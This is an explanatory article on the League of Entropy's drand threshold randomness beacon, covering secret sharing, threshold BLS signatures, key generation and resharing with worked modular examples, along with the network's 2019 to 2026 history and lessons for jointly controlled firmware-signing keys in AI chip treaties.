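# Threshold signing networks run by many organizations: the League of Entropy's record and its lessons for AI chip treaties

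## What a threshold randomness beacon is and why chip treaties might learn from one

A threshold signing network is a group of organizations that jointly control one digital signing key. Each organization holds a piece of the key, and a fixed number of them must cooperate to sign anything. The League of Entropy, a voluntary group of companies, universities and foundations in several countries, has run such a network since 2019. Its members use open-source software called drand to sign short messages on a fixed schedule, and they publish the results as random numbers that anyone can check.

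Such a network is meant for several parties who do not fully trust one another but must put a single signature on a stream of messages for years, without any of them owning the key. Giving the key to one party, or a copy to each, would break that condition, because anyone who holds the whole key owns it. Each party could instead sign with its own key, and recipients could count the signatures made with keys on an approved list. That works, but every receiving device has to store the list and learn of each change to it.

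A threshold signature uses a signing key divided among n holders. Any t of them can make the signature together, and fewer than t cannot. Each holder's piece of the key is called a share. A member is an organization that holds one or more shares and runs the computers (nodes) that use them. Everyone checks the group's signatures against a single group public key, which can stay the same while the members change. A verifier is any program or device that makes this check, such as a blockchain client or a chip.

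### Public randomness and the single operator

A randomness beacon publishes fresh random values at regular intervals. The computer scientist Michael Rabin proposed the idea to help people sign contracts at a distance. *Trust enhancement by multiple random beacons*, a 2002 paper, describes a beacon as a trusted source, such as a radio transmitter, whose signal nobody knows until it is broadcast to everyone. The values are useful when people must be able to see that a choice was fair, but not as passwords or encryption keys, because they are public.

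Eddie Tipton, the information security director of the US Multi-State Lottery Association, rigged its random number generator and won six times between 2005 and 2014. Cloudflare's *League of Entropy* (2019), the network company's announcement of the League, explains how he did it. On most days the generator took its starting value from a radioactive source and a Geiger counter. But when the date, weekday and time matched a pattern Tipton had planted in the code, it used a formula whose inputs he knew, so he could narrow the winning numbers to a small pool.

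Audits need the same protection, because an insider who chooses which precincts to recount can avoid the ones with bad counts. *Threshold Logical Clocks for Asynchronous Distributed Coordination and Consensus* (2019) gives jury selection and citizens' panels drawn by lot as further examples.

A newer use is auditing private AI test sets, whose owners cannot publish the questions without spoiling them. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) has the owner first commit to the whole set. A random value that the League publishes moments later then determines which questions the owner must reveal. The audit is much weaker if the owner can draw more than once. By the paper's figures, if 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the audit opens 100, the owner escapes detection with probability 0.35. If the owner can secretly try five times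 and publish the best result, that probability rises to 0.88.

Blockchains are the heaviest users. Filecoin, a network whose participants rent out storage, uses drand's values to choose who may add the next blocks. According to *The Finality Calculator* (2026), each of more than 3,000 storage providers computes a score from the round's random seed, and a cut-off on the scores produces an average of five blocks per round. A provider who could predict the seeds would know in advance which rounds it would win.

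All of these uses are exposed to the weaknesses of whoever runs the beacon. An operator can choose the "random" value to win a lottery, or generate the values early and leak them to accomplices. Even an honest operator may have bought hardware with a predictable generator hidden inside. The US standards agency NIST has run a beacon from a hardware source for years, but according to drand, its users cannot check that the numbers are random and have to trust the agency. That trust suffered after a backdoor was exposed in Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator designed by the US National Security Agency. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) records critics renaming NIST's service "the NSANIST Randomness Beacon".

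*SoK* (Raikwar and Gligoroski, 2022), a survey of beacons with many operators, sets out the goals of such a design. No participant or colluding group should be able to predict future values, bias them or prevent their publication, and any outsider should be able to verify each value. The League aims to meet these goals with a threshold signature.

### Sharing a secret modulo 11

Adi Shamir's secret sharing scheme uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. The scheme places the secret where a line crosses the vertical axis and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can then redraw the line and read off the secret. For a higher threshold t, the scheme replaces the line with a polynomial curve of degree t − 1, which takes t points to determine.

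The arithmetic runs modulo a prime, meaning that only the remainder after division by that prime counts. Take the prime 11, the secret 7, three holders and a threshold of two. A dealer picks a random slope, here 3, and evaluates f(x) = 7 + 3x:

- Holder 1 receives f(1) = 10.
- Holder 2 receives f(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11.
- Holder 3 receives f(3) = 16, which is 5 modulo 11.

If holders 1 and 2 meet, they see the value go from 10 at x = 1 to 2 at x = 2. The change is −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3 and the secret, the value at x = 0, is 10 − 3 = 7. If holders 1 and 3 meet instead, they see the value go from 10 to 5 in two steps. The change is −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so the slope is again 3 and the secret is again 7.

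Holder 1 cannot work out the secret alone. A secret of 0 with slope 10 fits the share, as does a secret of 1 with slope 9, and so on through all eleven possible secrets. A single share rules out none of them, however much computing power its holder has.

The same recovery works as a weighted sum, which matters for what follows. The weights, or Lagrange coefficients, depend only on which holders are present:

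λ_i = product, over the other holders j who are present, of j / (j − i)

For holders 1 and 2, the weights are 2 and −1, and 2·10 − 1·2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. For holders 1 and 3, the weights are 7 and 5 (dividing by 2 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 6), and 7·10 + 5·5 = 95, which is also 7 modulo 11.

A real network replaces 11 with a prime of 77 digits. It also has to eliminate the dealer, because the dealer knows the secret. The League's members did so with distributed key generation (DKG), a protocol in which they create shares of a new key that no one ever holds whole.

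### Signing without assembling the key

When holders pool their shares to recover the secret, somebody ends up with the whole key. A group that must sign for years must never let this happen. BLS signatures, named after Dan Boneh, Ben Lynn and Hovav Shacham, let the members compute the same weighted sum without showing anyone their shares.

The scheme works in a group of points on an elliptic curve, where raising a point to a power is easy but working out which power was used is supposed to be infeasible. However, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin has said that nation-states may be able to break BLS12-381, the curve drand uses, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures*. A hash function H turns the message m into a point H(m), and a lone signer with secret key s would publish H(m)^s. *Beyond Leaderless* (Abraham, Alpturer and colleagues,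 2026) uses this exponent notation for the threshold version, while drand's *Cryptography* writes the same operations as multiplication.

1. Member i, who holds the share s_i, publishes a partial signature σ_i = H(m)^(s_i).
2. Anyone who has collected t valid partial signatures combines them: σ = product of σ_i^(λ_i) = H(m)^(sum of λ_i·s_i) = H(m)^s.
3. A verifier checks σ against the group public key S = g^s, where g is a fixed public point.

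The modulo 11 example also works for signatures. If holders 1 and 2 sign, the combined signature is σ_1^2 · σ_2^(−1) = H(m)^18. If holders 1 and 3 sign, it is σ_1^7 · σ_3^5 = H(m)^95. Exponents in a group of eleven elements are also reduced modulo 11, so both signatures equal H(m)^7. The weighted sum takes place in the exponent, and no machine ever computes the 7.

The check in step 3 uses a pairing, a function e that takes one point from each of two groups and lets exponents move between them: e(P^a, Q^b) = e(P, Q)^(ab). The verifier tests whether

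e(σ, g) = e(H(m), S)

A genuine signature passes because both sides of the check equal e(H(m), g)^s. The verifier needs the message, the signature and the group public key, but no information about the members. A similar check using a public value g^(s_i) for each share detects a faulty partial signature before it can corrupt the combined signature.

This arrangement suits organizations that share little besides the key. To sign, each member sends one value without waiting for the others to reply, and an outsider can combine the values. The signature is a single point, and its size doesn't depend on the number of members. Any t members produce the same point, so the signature doesn't show who signed. This is harmless for a lottery but could be awkward for a group whose members must later answer for their votes.

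### From signature to random number

Each scheduled output of the beacon is called a round. In each round, the members sign a message, and the random value is a hash of the signature, σ. drand's *Concepts*, the software's specification, uses SHA-256 but allows applications to choose another secure hash. Hashing removes any pattern in how a computer encodes the signature, which is a curve point. Publishing σ with the random value lets anyone repeat the pairing check and the hash.

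Each message has exactly one valid BLS signature, so a member who withholds a partial signature can delay the result but cannot change it. In a naive scheme where each member announces a random number and the group adds them up, the last member could compute the total before announcing and stay silent if it was unfavorable.

It also follows that the beacon makes no new randomness after its key exists. The 2019 announcement emphasized the members' sources of unpredictability, such as Cloudflare's wall of lava lamps and the University of Chile's earthquake readings. These sources can affect the public values only while the members are creating the key. From then on, the key determines every output, and the numbers are unpredictable only to people who hold fewer than t shares.

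drand can build the message for a round in two ways:

- **Chained:** the members sign a hash of the round number r together with the previous round's signature, m = H(r ‖ σ_(r−1)), where ‖ means "followed by".
- **Unchained:** the members sign a hash of the round number alone, m = H(r).

In a chained network, nobody can sign round 1,000 before the signature for round 999 exists, and a verifier needs that earlier signature to rebuild the message. In an unchained network, a small program can check a round without any history, which helps blockchain applications where every stored byte costs money. However, the messages for all future rounds are already known, so a dishonest member could sell a partial signature for a lottery drawn next year, although a buyer would need t of them. Firmware signing looks more like the unchained case, since each message can be valid whatever came before it.

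### What t and n decide

Every threshold scheme has two limits, however good its software. Holders of t shares who collude can sign anything, and signing stops when more than n − t shares are absent.

Raising the threshold protects against more colluders but lets fewer nodes fail. A scheme with n shares and a threshold of t withstands t − 1 colluding shares and n − t missing ones, which always add up to n − 1. With 20 shares and a threshold of 11, ten colluders cannot produce a signature and nine nodes can fail. Raising the threshold to 15 protects against 14 colluders, but then losing six nodes stops signing. drand requires a threshold above half the nodes, so a dishonest minority cannot reach it. Day to day, an operator watches the number of working nodes beyond the threshold, since that is how many more can fail without stopping signing.

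Collusion does less damage to a beacon than the general rule suggests. drand's *Security Model* states that an attacker who controls a threshold of nodes can derive every future value but cannot change any of them, because the schedule determines which messages are signed. The attacker could profit by betting on the outcomes, and the published record would look normal. An attacker who controlled a threshold of a firmware-signing group could also choose what to sign.

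A member that refuses to sign has the same effect as one whose server has crashed, and the protocol cannot distinguish the two. A hostile member can exploit this by knocking enough other nodes offline that the remaining members are one partial signature short without it. It can then add its own partial signature privately to complete the group's signature, use the random value, and release it when it likes.

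When a drand network stalls, the nodes keep sending their partial signatures for the missing round. Once enough nodes are back, they work through the backlog as fast as they can until they catch up. The missed values are the same ones the network would have produced on time, and a lottery can usually wait for them.

### Why AI chips come in

If a chip accepts only signed firmware, whoever can sign the firmware controls the chip. On consumer devices that is normally the manufacturer, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes in a design for AI chips with a built-in processor that enforces agreed rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also considers licences for individual jobs, where a chip would run a workload only after receiving a valid signature. Under a treaty, a side that controlled such a key could loosen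 the rules for itself or shut down the other side's data centres. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, raise a similar worry, that one bloc might exploit flaws in a licensing mechanism to restrict another's chips. They consider requiring all of a set of approvers, or a supermajority of the parties, to consent to an update. A threshold signature is one way to build such a rule into a chip, but the parties, like the League, would have to keep a joint key safe and usable for as long as the chips are in service.

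The League has worked on that problem across borders. The League of Entropy's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service* lists partners in the United States, China, Switzerland, Chile, South Africa and elsewhere. It describes them as unrelated organizations that keep one another at "arm's length" on information security. However, the partners are volunteers, and they don't have to judge whether a round number should be signed.

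The League is one long-running case, and most of its documentation comes from the people who maintain it. League of Entropy's *Advancing Threshold Cryptography*, for example, comes from the association that operates the League and develops drand. The League's own site puts its membership at "over twenty" organizations, while drand's puts it at 15. There are fewer outside measurements. Karamuk and colleagues ran their audit servers against the live beacon and found that the latest round available from a public relay, a server that passes the values on to users, was often behind schedule.

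Outsiders can verify part of the record without trusting anyone. They can check each published signature against the group public key, which confirms that the same key has stayed in use. They cannot tell from the signatures whether t members ever secretly pooled their shares, or why a ceremony failed. The maintainers' own account is the main source on what caused failures and how the members responded.

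## Creating a key nobody holds, 2019 to 2020

### From a research protocol to an experiment

The League's software came out of the Decentralized and Distributed Systems laboratory (DEDIS) at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. The research behind it started at Yale with Ewa Syta's doctoral work on public randomness, supervised by Michael Fischer and Bryan Ford. According to Cloudflare's *Background*, a short history of the project, Ford moved to EPFL in 2015 and his new group joined the work.

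In 2017 they published a design called RandHerd, a beacon meant to scale to thousands of nodes by dividing them into small groups. Ford and Gailly (2020) report in *Distributed Randomness* that the procedure for replacing a failed leader was difficult to implement, and that the tree along which nodes passed messages was difficult to maintain when nodes failed.

Nicolas Gailly, then a doctoral student in the laboratory, began coding drand in September 2017 with help from his colleague Philipp Jovanovic. In Protocol Labs' *Announcing the League of Entropy Mainnet Upgrade*, Gailly recalls that drand "started as a fun project to implement and play with". He dropped the leader and the tree from the signing process, so each drand node sends its partial signature to all the others. The number of messages grows with the square of the number of nodes, which is manageable for twenty organizations but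 would be a burden for thousands. The laboratory was also working with DFINITY, a blockchain developer that had designed a similar beacon and had already written fast code for pairings.

The League launched on 17 June 2019. Its founders were Cloudflare, EPFL, Kudelski Security, the University of Chile and Protocol Labs, the company behind Filecoin. Protocol Labs had by then hired Gailly. The network published a 512-bit value every 60 seconds. Cloudflare counted eight beacons, but they were less independent of one another than eight separate organizations would be. Its list of contributors had only seven entries, and three of those were EPFL and two EPFL researchers, Jovanovic and Ludovic Barman.

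According to Kudelski Security's *drand and the League of Entropy is LIVE* (2019), the network had reached round 18,690 by the launch. At one round a minute, that many rounds take almost 13 days, so the members must have created their key in early June.

The same post describes the network's limits. The members had set the threshold at n − 2, so the beacon would stop if three nodes failed at once. The high threshold did give strong protection against collusion. If each of the eight beacons held one share, signing would take six of them, so five dishonest holders could not produce a signature. The software was in beta, and nobody had yet audited it. An early drand README warned people not to use it for anything critical to security.

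### Every member deals

Distributed key generation removes the single dealer of Shamir's scheme by making every member a dealer. Each member picks its own secret and deals shares of it to the whole group. The group's key is the sum of all these secrets, but no member ever computes it.

drand's specification calls its protocol joint Feldman, while the project's introduction to cryptography calls it Pedersen's DKG. Both names refer to the same procedure, in which the members run Paul Feldman's verifiable secret sharing side by side, one copy for each dealer. It has up to three phases of messages and a last step that each node carries out alone:

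1. **Deal.** Each member draws a random polynomial with t coefficients. It encrypts one share for each of the other members and signs the bundle. It also publishes a commitment to each coefficient: the fixed public point g raised to that coefficient.
2. **Response.** Each member decrypts the shares meant for it and checks them against the dealers' commitments. It then broadcasts a verdict on every dealer, either success or a complaint. A share that never arrived also leads to a complaint.
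3. **Justification.** A dealer who faces a complaint publishes the disputed share unencrypted, so that everyone can check it. If all the verdicts were good, the members skip this phase.
4. **Finish.** Each member drops the dealers who failed to justify themselves and adds up the shares it received from the rest. The total is its share of the group's key.

The previous example, with three holders, a threshold of two and arithmetic modulo 11, can now do without its dealer. Member 1 draws 2 + x, member 2 draws 4 + 5x and member 3 draws 1 + 8x. Each evaluates its own line at 1, 2 and 3:

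| Dealer | For member 1 | For member 2 | For member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1: 2 + x | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Member 2: 4 + 5x | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Member 3: 1 + 8x | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Sum modulo 11 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The bottom row holds the same three shares that a single dealer produced from 7 + 3x. They match because the constants 2, 4 and 1 add up to 7, and the slopes 1, 5 and 8 add up to 14, which is 3 modulo 11. Member 1 knows its own constant, 2, but has only one point on each of the other two lines, so it learns nothing about the 4 or the 1.

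A small group of numbers can stand in for the elliptic curve to show how the commitments work. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat after eleven steps, so exponents behave like numbers modulo 11. Member 2, whose line is 4 + 5x, publishes 2^4 = 16 and 2^5 = 9. Member 3 receives the share 8 from member 2 and tests whether

2^8 = 16 · 9^3

Both sides equal 3 modulo 23, so the share lies on the line that member 2 committed to. If member 2 had sent a 9 instead, the left side would have been 6, and member 3 would have complained. Multiplying the three commitments to the constants gives the group public key, 4 · 16 · 2 = 128, or 13 modulo 23, which equals 2^7 in this group. Anyone can compute this key without knowing the 7. In a group this small they could then find the 7 by trying every exponent, but on a curve used in practice that search is supposed to be infeasible.

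Publishing a disputed share usually gives nothing away, because either the complaint is false and the complaining member already had the share, or it is true and the dealer is dishonest, so its secret was never safe. An honest dealer's secret can leak, though, if a share gets lost on the way. Suppose member 2's share for member 3, which is 8, goes missing and member 2 publishes it. Member 1 can combine it with its own share, 9, and work out member 2's secret.

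The protocol depends on timing. drand's security model assumes that every message arrives within a bounded time, that the nodes' clocks agree to within a second, and that fewer than half of the members are malicious. The software enforces the first assumption with a timeout on each phase. With a 30-second timeout, the three phases take at most 90 seconds, and less if all the expected messages arrive early. An attacker who floods an honest member's connection during that time can get that member excluded from the group.

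The protocol also assumes that every member receives the same broadcast from a dealer, which drand does not fully guarantee. A malicious dealer could send one set of commitments to half of the members and a different set to the other half, leaving the two halves with different public keys. The operators would notice at once, because each node publishes its resulting public key and the beacon would fail to advance, but they would have to start again.

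Each member draws its polynomial using its own source of randomness. drand uses the operating system's generator by default, but an operator can mix in another source, as Cloudflare did with its lava lamps. Kudelski Security combined its system's generator with a secret key, so that someone who predicted the generator's output still could not reproduce the result. The total of the members' constants is unpredictable if at least one constant is truly random and stays secret, even if every other source is poor.

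### A key that an attacker can nudge

Joint Feldman has a known flaw that lets a dishonest member influence the group's key. Suppose member 3 deliberately sends one bad share, then reads the other members' commitments before deciding whether to answer the complaint. If it answers, it stays in and the group public key is 13. If it keeps silent, the others drop it, and the key is the product of the two remaining commitments, 4 · 16 = 64, which is 18 modulo 23. Member 3 can choose whichever key it prefers. If half of all possible keys have a property it wants, this raises its chance of getting one from 1/2 to 3/4.

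Member 3's ability to choose between two secret keys seems to matter little for a signing key, because member 3 knows neither of them. It cannot sign with either, so it cannot work out which would produce better lottery numbers. The same ability would be a fatal flaw if the key itself were the random number.

According to drand's security model, Gennaro and colleagues, who proved the bias, also proved that it does no harm in certain signature schemes that rely on the difficulty of finding an exponent. BLS relies on a related problem, computational Diffie–Hellman, which is to compute g^(ab) given g^a and g^b. drand's developers acknowledge that nobody has strictly extended the proof to BLS, though they believe the bias is harmless there too. They also cite a proof by Galindo and colleagues that threshold BLS is a secure source of randomness. drand's introduction to cryptography describes the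 biased key as safe for threshold signing without mentioning this gap.

The developers' judgment is reasonable, because an attacker could exploit the bias only by recognizing weak keys from their public half, and nobody has described such keys. But it is still an assumption, which the League accepted to get a simpler protocol.

### The ceremony of July 2020

In spring 2020 a team at Protocol Labs set out to turn the experiment into a production service. The members would create a new key in a ceremony, an event at which they all run the protocol together.

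They practised on a test network first. They planned to expand it to 11 nodes on 16 July, but two members had problems and the network ended up with nine (drand, 2020). Four days later, they held a ceremony to remove members who were moving to the production network, expecting nine nodes to remain, but only eight did (drand, 2020).

The production ceremony took place on 22 July. It began at 14:43 UTC, and the operators declared success at 15:24, according to the maintenance log of drand (2020). Protocol Labs dates the ceremony to 21 July, the day it shut down its node on the old network. Nine nodes took part, with a threshold of five. Compared with 2019, the members had accepted somewhat less protection against collusion in exchange for much more tolerance of failure. Four colluding members could not produce a signature, and the network could now run with four nodes down. Five is also the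 lowest threshold that drand allows for nine nodes.

drand's *Deployment guide* sets out the procedure for version 1 of the software, which the ceremony used. One operator acts as leader and runs the setup command before anyone else. The command fixes the number of nodes, the threshold, the time between rounds and a password of at least 32 characters. The other operators, who need to have the password already, then run a command that connects their nodes to the leader's.

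According to drand's *Specification*, each node sends the leader its address, its public key, proof that it knows the password, and a signature showing that it holds the matching private key. When the expected number of nodes has reported, the leader lists them all in a group file, signs it and sends it out. The leader then sends its first key-generation message, and when the other nodes receive it, they send their own deals and start their timers.

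From that point, all the nodes had to stay online with their clocks synchronized until the last phase ended. The cryptography takes a minute or two, but the ceremony took 41 minutes. Much of the remaining time was probably spent waiting for people. A test ceremony a week later failed, and drand's log shows that during it the operators were waiting for all partners to start the process.

The leader has no more power than anyone else once the dealing starts, but drand's security model assumes it is fully honest while it compiles the list of members. The password shows that a node's operator received an invitation, but not which organization the operator works for. A dishonest leader could have entered five of its own machines under other names and obtained the whole key. Operators can guard against this by checking that they recognize everyone in the finished group file.

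It is not clear which organizations held the nine shares. The League's August announcement names 14 members, so at least five of them did not take part. Tierion, a blockchain company, was probably one of them, because its nodes were still failing to join in September, according to drand's *Mainnet Q3/2020 onboarding ceremony* (2020).

Some members ran more than one node. Protocol Labs had planned on three and apparently entered two, having put off the third until the next ceremony. In the League of Entropy (2020) press release, a Kudelski Security executive said the company provided three sources of randomness. If those were three nodes with shares, and all three were present in July, the two companies together held five shares, which was enough to sign. There is no sign that either company acted improperly, but a rule requiring five of nine shares protects less than it seems to if two organizations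 hold five.

### Why the members abandoned the 2019 key

drand can issue new shares of an old key to a changed group, and the 2020 network could have taken in its new members that way. The obstacle was the curve. Davidson, in *Inside the Entropy*, explains that the 2019 network used a pairing-friendly curve called bn256, for which Cloudflare had written fast code. The production network uses BLS12-381. drand (2020) gave two reasons for the switch: better security, and compatibility with blockchains such as Filecoin and Ethereum 2.0.

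A group's public key is a point on a specific curve. Resharing leaves that point unchanged, so it cannot move the group to another curve. The members had to generate a new key, and every verifier had to replace the old public key with the new one.

The interval between rounds also changed, from 60 seconds to 30. drand identifies each chain of random values by a hash of the public key, the interval, the starting time and other details. Applications store this information as their root of trust, and it stays the same even when the membership changes. If any of those details changes, applications treat the result as a different chain.

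The maintenance notice had warned that the network would restart from scratch and be down in the meantime. Protocol Labs' old node was off by 14:34 UTC on 21 July, and the new key did not exist until almost 25 hours later. The League could accept the outage because the old network was an experiment with no known production users.

### Nodes behind relays

In 2019 anyone could request a random value directly from a member's node. The machines that held the shares were therefore open to the whole internet, and anyone could try to overload them. The production network, which drand announced on 10 August 2020, has three layers:

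- The drand nodes hold the shares, and exchange partial signatures with one another.
- Relays fetch the finished values from the nodes and pass them on.
- A distribution network delivers the values to the public. At launch it included commercial content delivery networks, a peer-to-peer messaging system, a Tor service and a Twitter bot.

A relay can delay or withhold a value but cannot forge one, because any client can check the value's signature against the group public key. Relays need no key shares and no special trust, so the League can add as many as it likes.

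The operators' current rules for protecting a node appear in drand's *Getting Started*. Each node must accept connections only from addresses on an approved list, and its relay must run on a separate machine. Operators must not use a content delivery network that belongs to another member, which in practice means Cloudflare. This is probably to keep trouble at one company from affecting several members. Staff must log in with two-factor authentication, preferably with a physical key, and tell the other members immediately if an intruder gets in.

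The guide also recommends securely backing up the folder that contains the node's keys. Backups guard against losing a share, which would weaken the network, but each one is another copy that could be stolen.

The guide recommends a modest machine, comparable to Amazon's "micro" class, with 8 GB of memory and at least one megabit per second of dedicated bandwidth. Staff account for most of the cost of membership. The 2020 launch added a public status page, monitoring that alerts operators to incidents, and measurements of the service from several places around the world. Kudelski Security had its security operations centre watch its nodes. The current rules require each member to have named operators whom the others can reach. Later project milestones on Karma, a site for tracking funded projects, include an on-call rotation.

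The security firm Sigma Prime audited the code before the launch, and the developers wrote a full specification and a security model. They also kept a test network where they tried new versions first.

The League adopted its first governance rules at the same time. In 2019 a newcomer only had to email a request and wait for approval. The new rules set membership requirements and an admission procedure, with the aim of preventing any single organization from controlling the network. By January 2021, the League was assessing, voting on and adding new members every quarter, according to drand's *QRL joins The League of Entropy* (2021). Candidates now need experience running critical infrastructure and must prove themselves on the test network before they receive a share of the production key, according to drand's *Join us as a partner!* The 2020 announcement mentions procedures for adding members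 but none for expelling them.

### Filecoin starts to depend on the beacon

Filecoin was drand's first production user. A storage provider chosen to add a block and collect the reward must be able to prove to the others that it won (Filecoin, 2020). It can do so because anyone can check drand's values.

Filecoin's software uses a block's time to calculate which drand round it needs. It subtracts one block period and the beacon's starting time, divides by the interval between rounds, and adds one. This calculation is only useful if every round eventually exists, which the catch-up mode that drand added in 2020 made possible.

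It doesn't help while an outage lasts. Filecoin's specification says that any drand outage "will effectively halt Filecoin block production", because providers cannot create blocks without new randomness. A halted blockchain processes no payments and accepts no new storage deals.

Protocol Labs had created Filecoin, it employed the team that developed drand, and it ran several of the nodes. That gave it a strong reason to pay for the League's upkeep, but it also meant that one company's decisions affected the blockchain, the software and part of the key. If other members missed a ceremony or neglected a server, they could now help stop a network in which other people had money at stake.

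## Changing the members while keeping the key, 2020 to 2026

Once Filecoin depended on the beacon, the League could not replace its key as easily as it had in July 2020, because every Filecoin node would have needed new software. But the League still had to admit new members and let others leave. It does this by resharing, which means issuing new shares of the same secret, possibly to different members and with a different threshold, while the group public key stays the same.

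### Sharing the shares

In a resharing, the old holders act as dealers and the new holders receive. drand allows the two groups to overlap or to have no members in common. The procedure follows the phases of the original key generation, but the arithmetic differs:

1. Each old holder draws a polynomial with as many coefficients as the new group's threshold. The constant is the holder's own share, and the other coefficients are random. The holder sends each new member one point on this curve.
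2. Each new member checks its point against the dealer's commitments. It also checks that the dealer really started from its old share.
3. Each new member takes the points it received from t old holders, multiplies them by those holders' Lagrange coefficients and adds them up. The total is its new share.

Suppose the three holders in the earlier example have shares 10, 2 and 5 and a threshold of two. They want to hand over to a group of four with a threshold of three. Holder 2 is offline, so holders 1 and 3 deal. Holder 1 draws the polynomial 10 + 2x + x² and holder 3 draws 5 + x + 4x². The weights for this pair are 7 and 5, as before.

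| | New member 1 | New member 2 | New member 3 | New member 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From old holder 1 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| From old holder 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| New share: 7 × first row + 5 × second row, modulo 11 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The new shares lie on the weighted sum of the two dealers' curves, which is 7 + 8x + 5x² modulo 11. Its constant term is 7·10 + 5·5 = 95, which is 7 modulo 11, so the secret has not changed. New members 1, 2 and 3 hold the shares 9, 10 and 10 and have weights 3, −3 and 1, so their shares combine to 3·9 − 3·10 + 10 = 7. Two new members cannot sign, although two old ones could. Nobody computed the secret during the change, and each new member saw only one point on each dealer's curve, so none of them learned the old shares, 10 and 5.

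If a dealer started from a number other than its old share, the group would end up with a different key. The old commitments prevent this. In the group of powers of 2 modulo 23, the old line 7 + 3x has the commitments 13 and 8, so anyone can calculate that the commitment to holder 3's share must be 13 · 8³ = 9. If holder 3 dealt from 6 instead of 5, its first commitment would be 18, and the new members would reject its points.

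The new members must also all use the same dealers, because a different set would produce a different curve. drand's nodes therefore sort the valid dealers by index and use the first t.

According to drand, a resharing needs at least t of the old nodes to be online and honest, and at least as many of the new nodes as the new threshold. Holder 2 contributed nothing in the example, so a group can remove a member without its consent or even its knowledge. But a group that has fallen below its threshold cannot repair itself this way, because resharing takes as many old holders as signing does. Members therefore have to replace failing nodes while they still have spare ones.

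A failed ceremony need not interrupt the beacon. The nodes sign with their old shares until an agreed transition time, and they keep using those shares if the ceremony fails.

### Old shares still work

drand's security model describes an attacker's stolen share as invalid after a resharing. This is true inside the new group, whose nodes reject partial signatures made with old shares. But the old holders don't need the new group, because any t of their shares still determine the secret. If old holders 1 and 2 kept their 10 and 2, they can still compute 2·10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. Their signature passes every verifier, because the group public key is the same.

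The threshold for the production key rose from five in July 2020 to 12 by the end of that year. Anyone who obtained five of the July shares could still sign with the key, so the higher threshold gave no protection against collusion among the July members. As the previous section explained, two companies may have held five of those shares between them. A key is only as safe from collusion as its weakest epoch, the period between two successful ceremonies during which one set of shares is in use.

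Resharing does help against slow theft. Suppose a thief steals old holder 1's share, 10, and later steals the new shares 9 and 10 from new members 1 and 2. These three numbers fit all eleven possible secrets, because the old share and the new ones lie on different curves. A thief has to collect a full threshold of shares from a single epoch, so drand recommends resharing often, even among the same nodes.

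This protection can fail if the thief also took the node's long-term private key, as drand's security model assumes for any corrupted node. The dealers encrypt the node's new share so that this key can decrypt it, then send it in a bundle with the other nodes' shares. If the operator keeps the same key, a thief who obtains the bundle can read the new share. An operator recovering from an intrusion should therefore replace the long-term key before the next ceremony.

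Each resharing also leaves behind another complete set of old shares. A set becomes harmless only when fewer than t of its n shares remain, so at least n − t + 1 holders must delete theirs. In the July 2020 group, that was five of the nine.

Outsiders cannot confirm that members have deleted their old shares. A share is a 32-byte number, and an auditor who watches a member wipe its disks cannot know whether someone copied the number earlier. Even careful members may still have old shares in the backups that drand recommends making before network events.

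The League has asked users to rely on such a deletion. In 2023 it decided to close fastnet, a second production network with its own key. Romailler announced in *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet* (2023) that the members "will be deleting their secret shares". People had used fastnet to encrypt messages that would open only when the network signed a particular future round, and Romailler warned that messages set to open after the shutdown would stay encrypted. But fastnet had 21 nodes and a threshold of 11, so any 11 holders who kept their shares could together still decrypt those messages.

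#### What secure hardware could change

The League's operators keep their shares on ordinary servers. The operators' guide asks for encrypted disks but does not require special hardware to store the shares.

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that uses a key internally without releasing it. If each member kept its share in one, neither an administrator nor a thief with a stolen backup could copy the share. The resharing would also have to run inside the device, because a dealer needs its share to build its polynomial. The device could then erase the old share when the new one took effect and sign a statement that it had done so. Outsiders would have to trust the device's manufacturer instead of each member's staff.

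A departing member could still keep its share from being erased by disconnecting its device beforehand. drand lets a departing node stop once it has dealt, or skip the handover entirely. A device that misses the handover still holds a working share, and its owner can sign with the share without extracting it. The designers could make shares expire on a fixed date, but then a delayed ceremony might destroy the key. They would also have to decide whether to allow backups, which might leave a share on a second device after the first had erased it. Without backups, a few broken devices could stop the group from signing.

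Hardware introduced later would not protect shares that members had already held on ordinary servers. Those shares become worthless only when the network creates a new key and every verifier has the new public key. Likewise, a state that withdrew from a treaty would keep a share that still worked when combined with others from the same epoch.

### Who has belonged to the League

The number of organizations that hold old shares depends on who has come and gone. Dated lists and announcements give most of the history.

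| Date | Organizations | Names that appear | Names that disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 5 | Cloudflare, EPFL, Kudelski Security, Protocol Labs, University of Chile | |
| August 2020 | 14 | C4DT, ChainSafe, cLabs, Emerald Onion, Ethereum Foundation, IC3, PTisp, Tierion, UCL | |
| December 2020 | no count | QRL Foundation | |
| 2021 to early 2023 | no count | ZenGo, StorSwift, IPFSForce, KEN Labs | |
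| 2023 | 17 or 18 | Automata Network, DIA (on the test network) | IC3, ZenGo |
| 2024 | no count | Tangle Network | |
| 2025 | 24 | Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts, ZKV, Chengdu University of Information Technology, Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) | |
| July 2026 | 15 | | unnamed alumni |

The August 2020 names come from drand's launch announcement. The announcements for ZenGo, StorSwift and IPFSForce on drand's blog fall between those for QRL and Automata. KEN Labs comes just before Automata on an undated list of 18 members kept by Cloudflare. ZenGo, StorSwift, IPFSForce and KEN Labs may be the four new members that drand's *2022 Year in Review* mentions but doesn't name. If so, nobody new joined in 2021.

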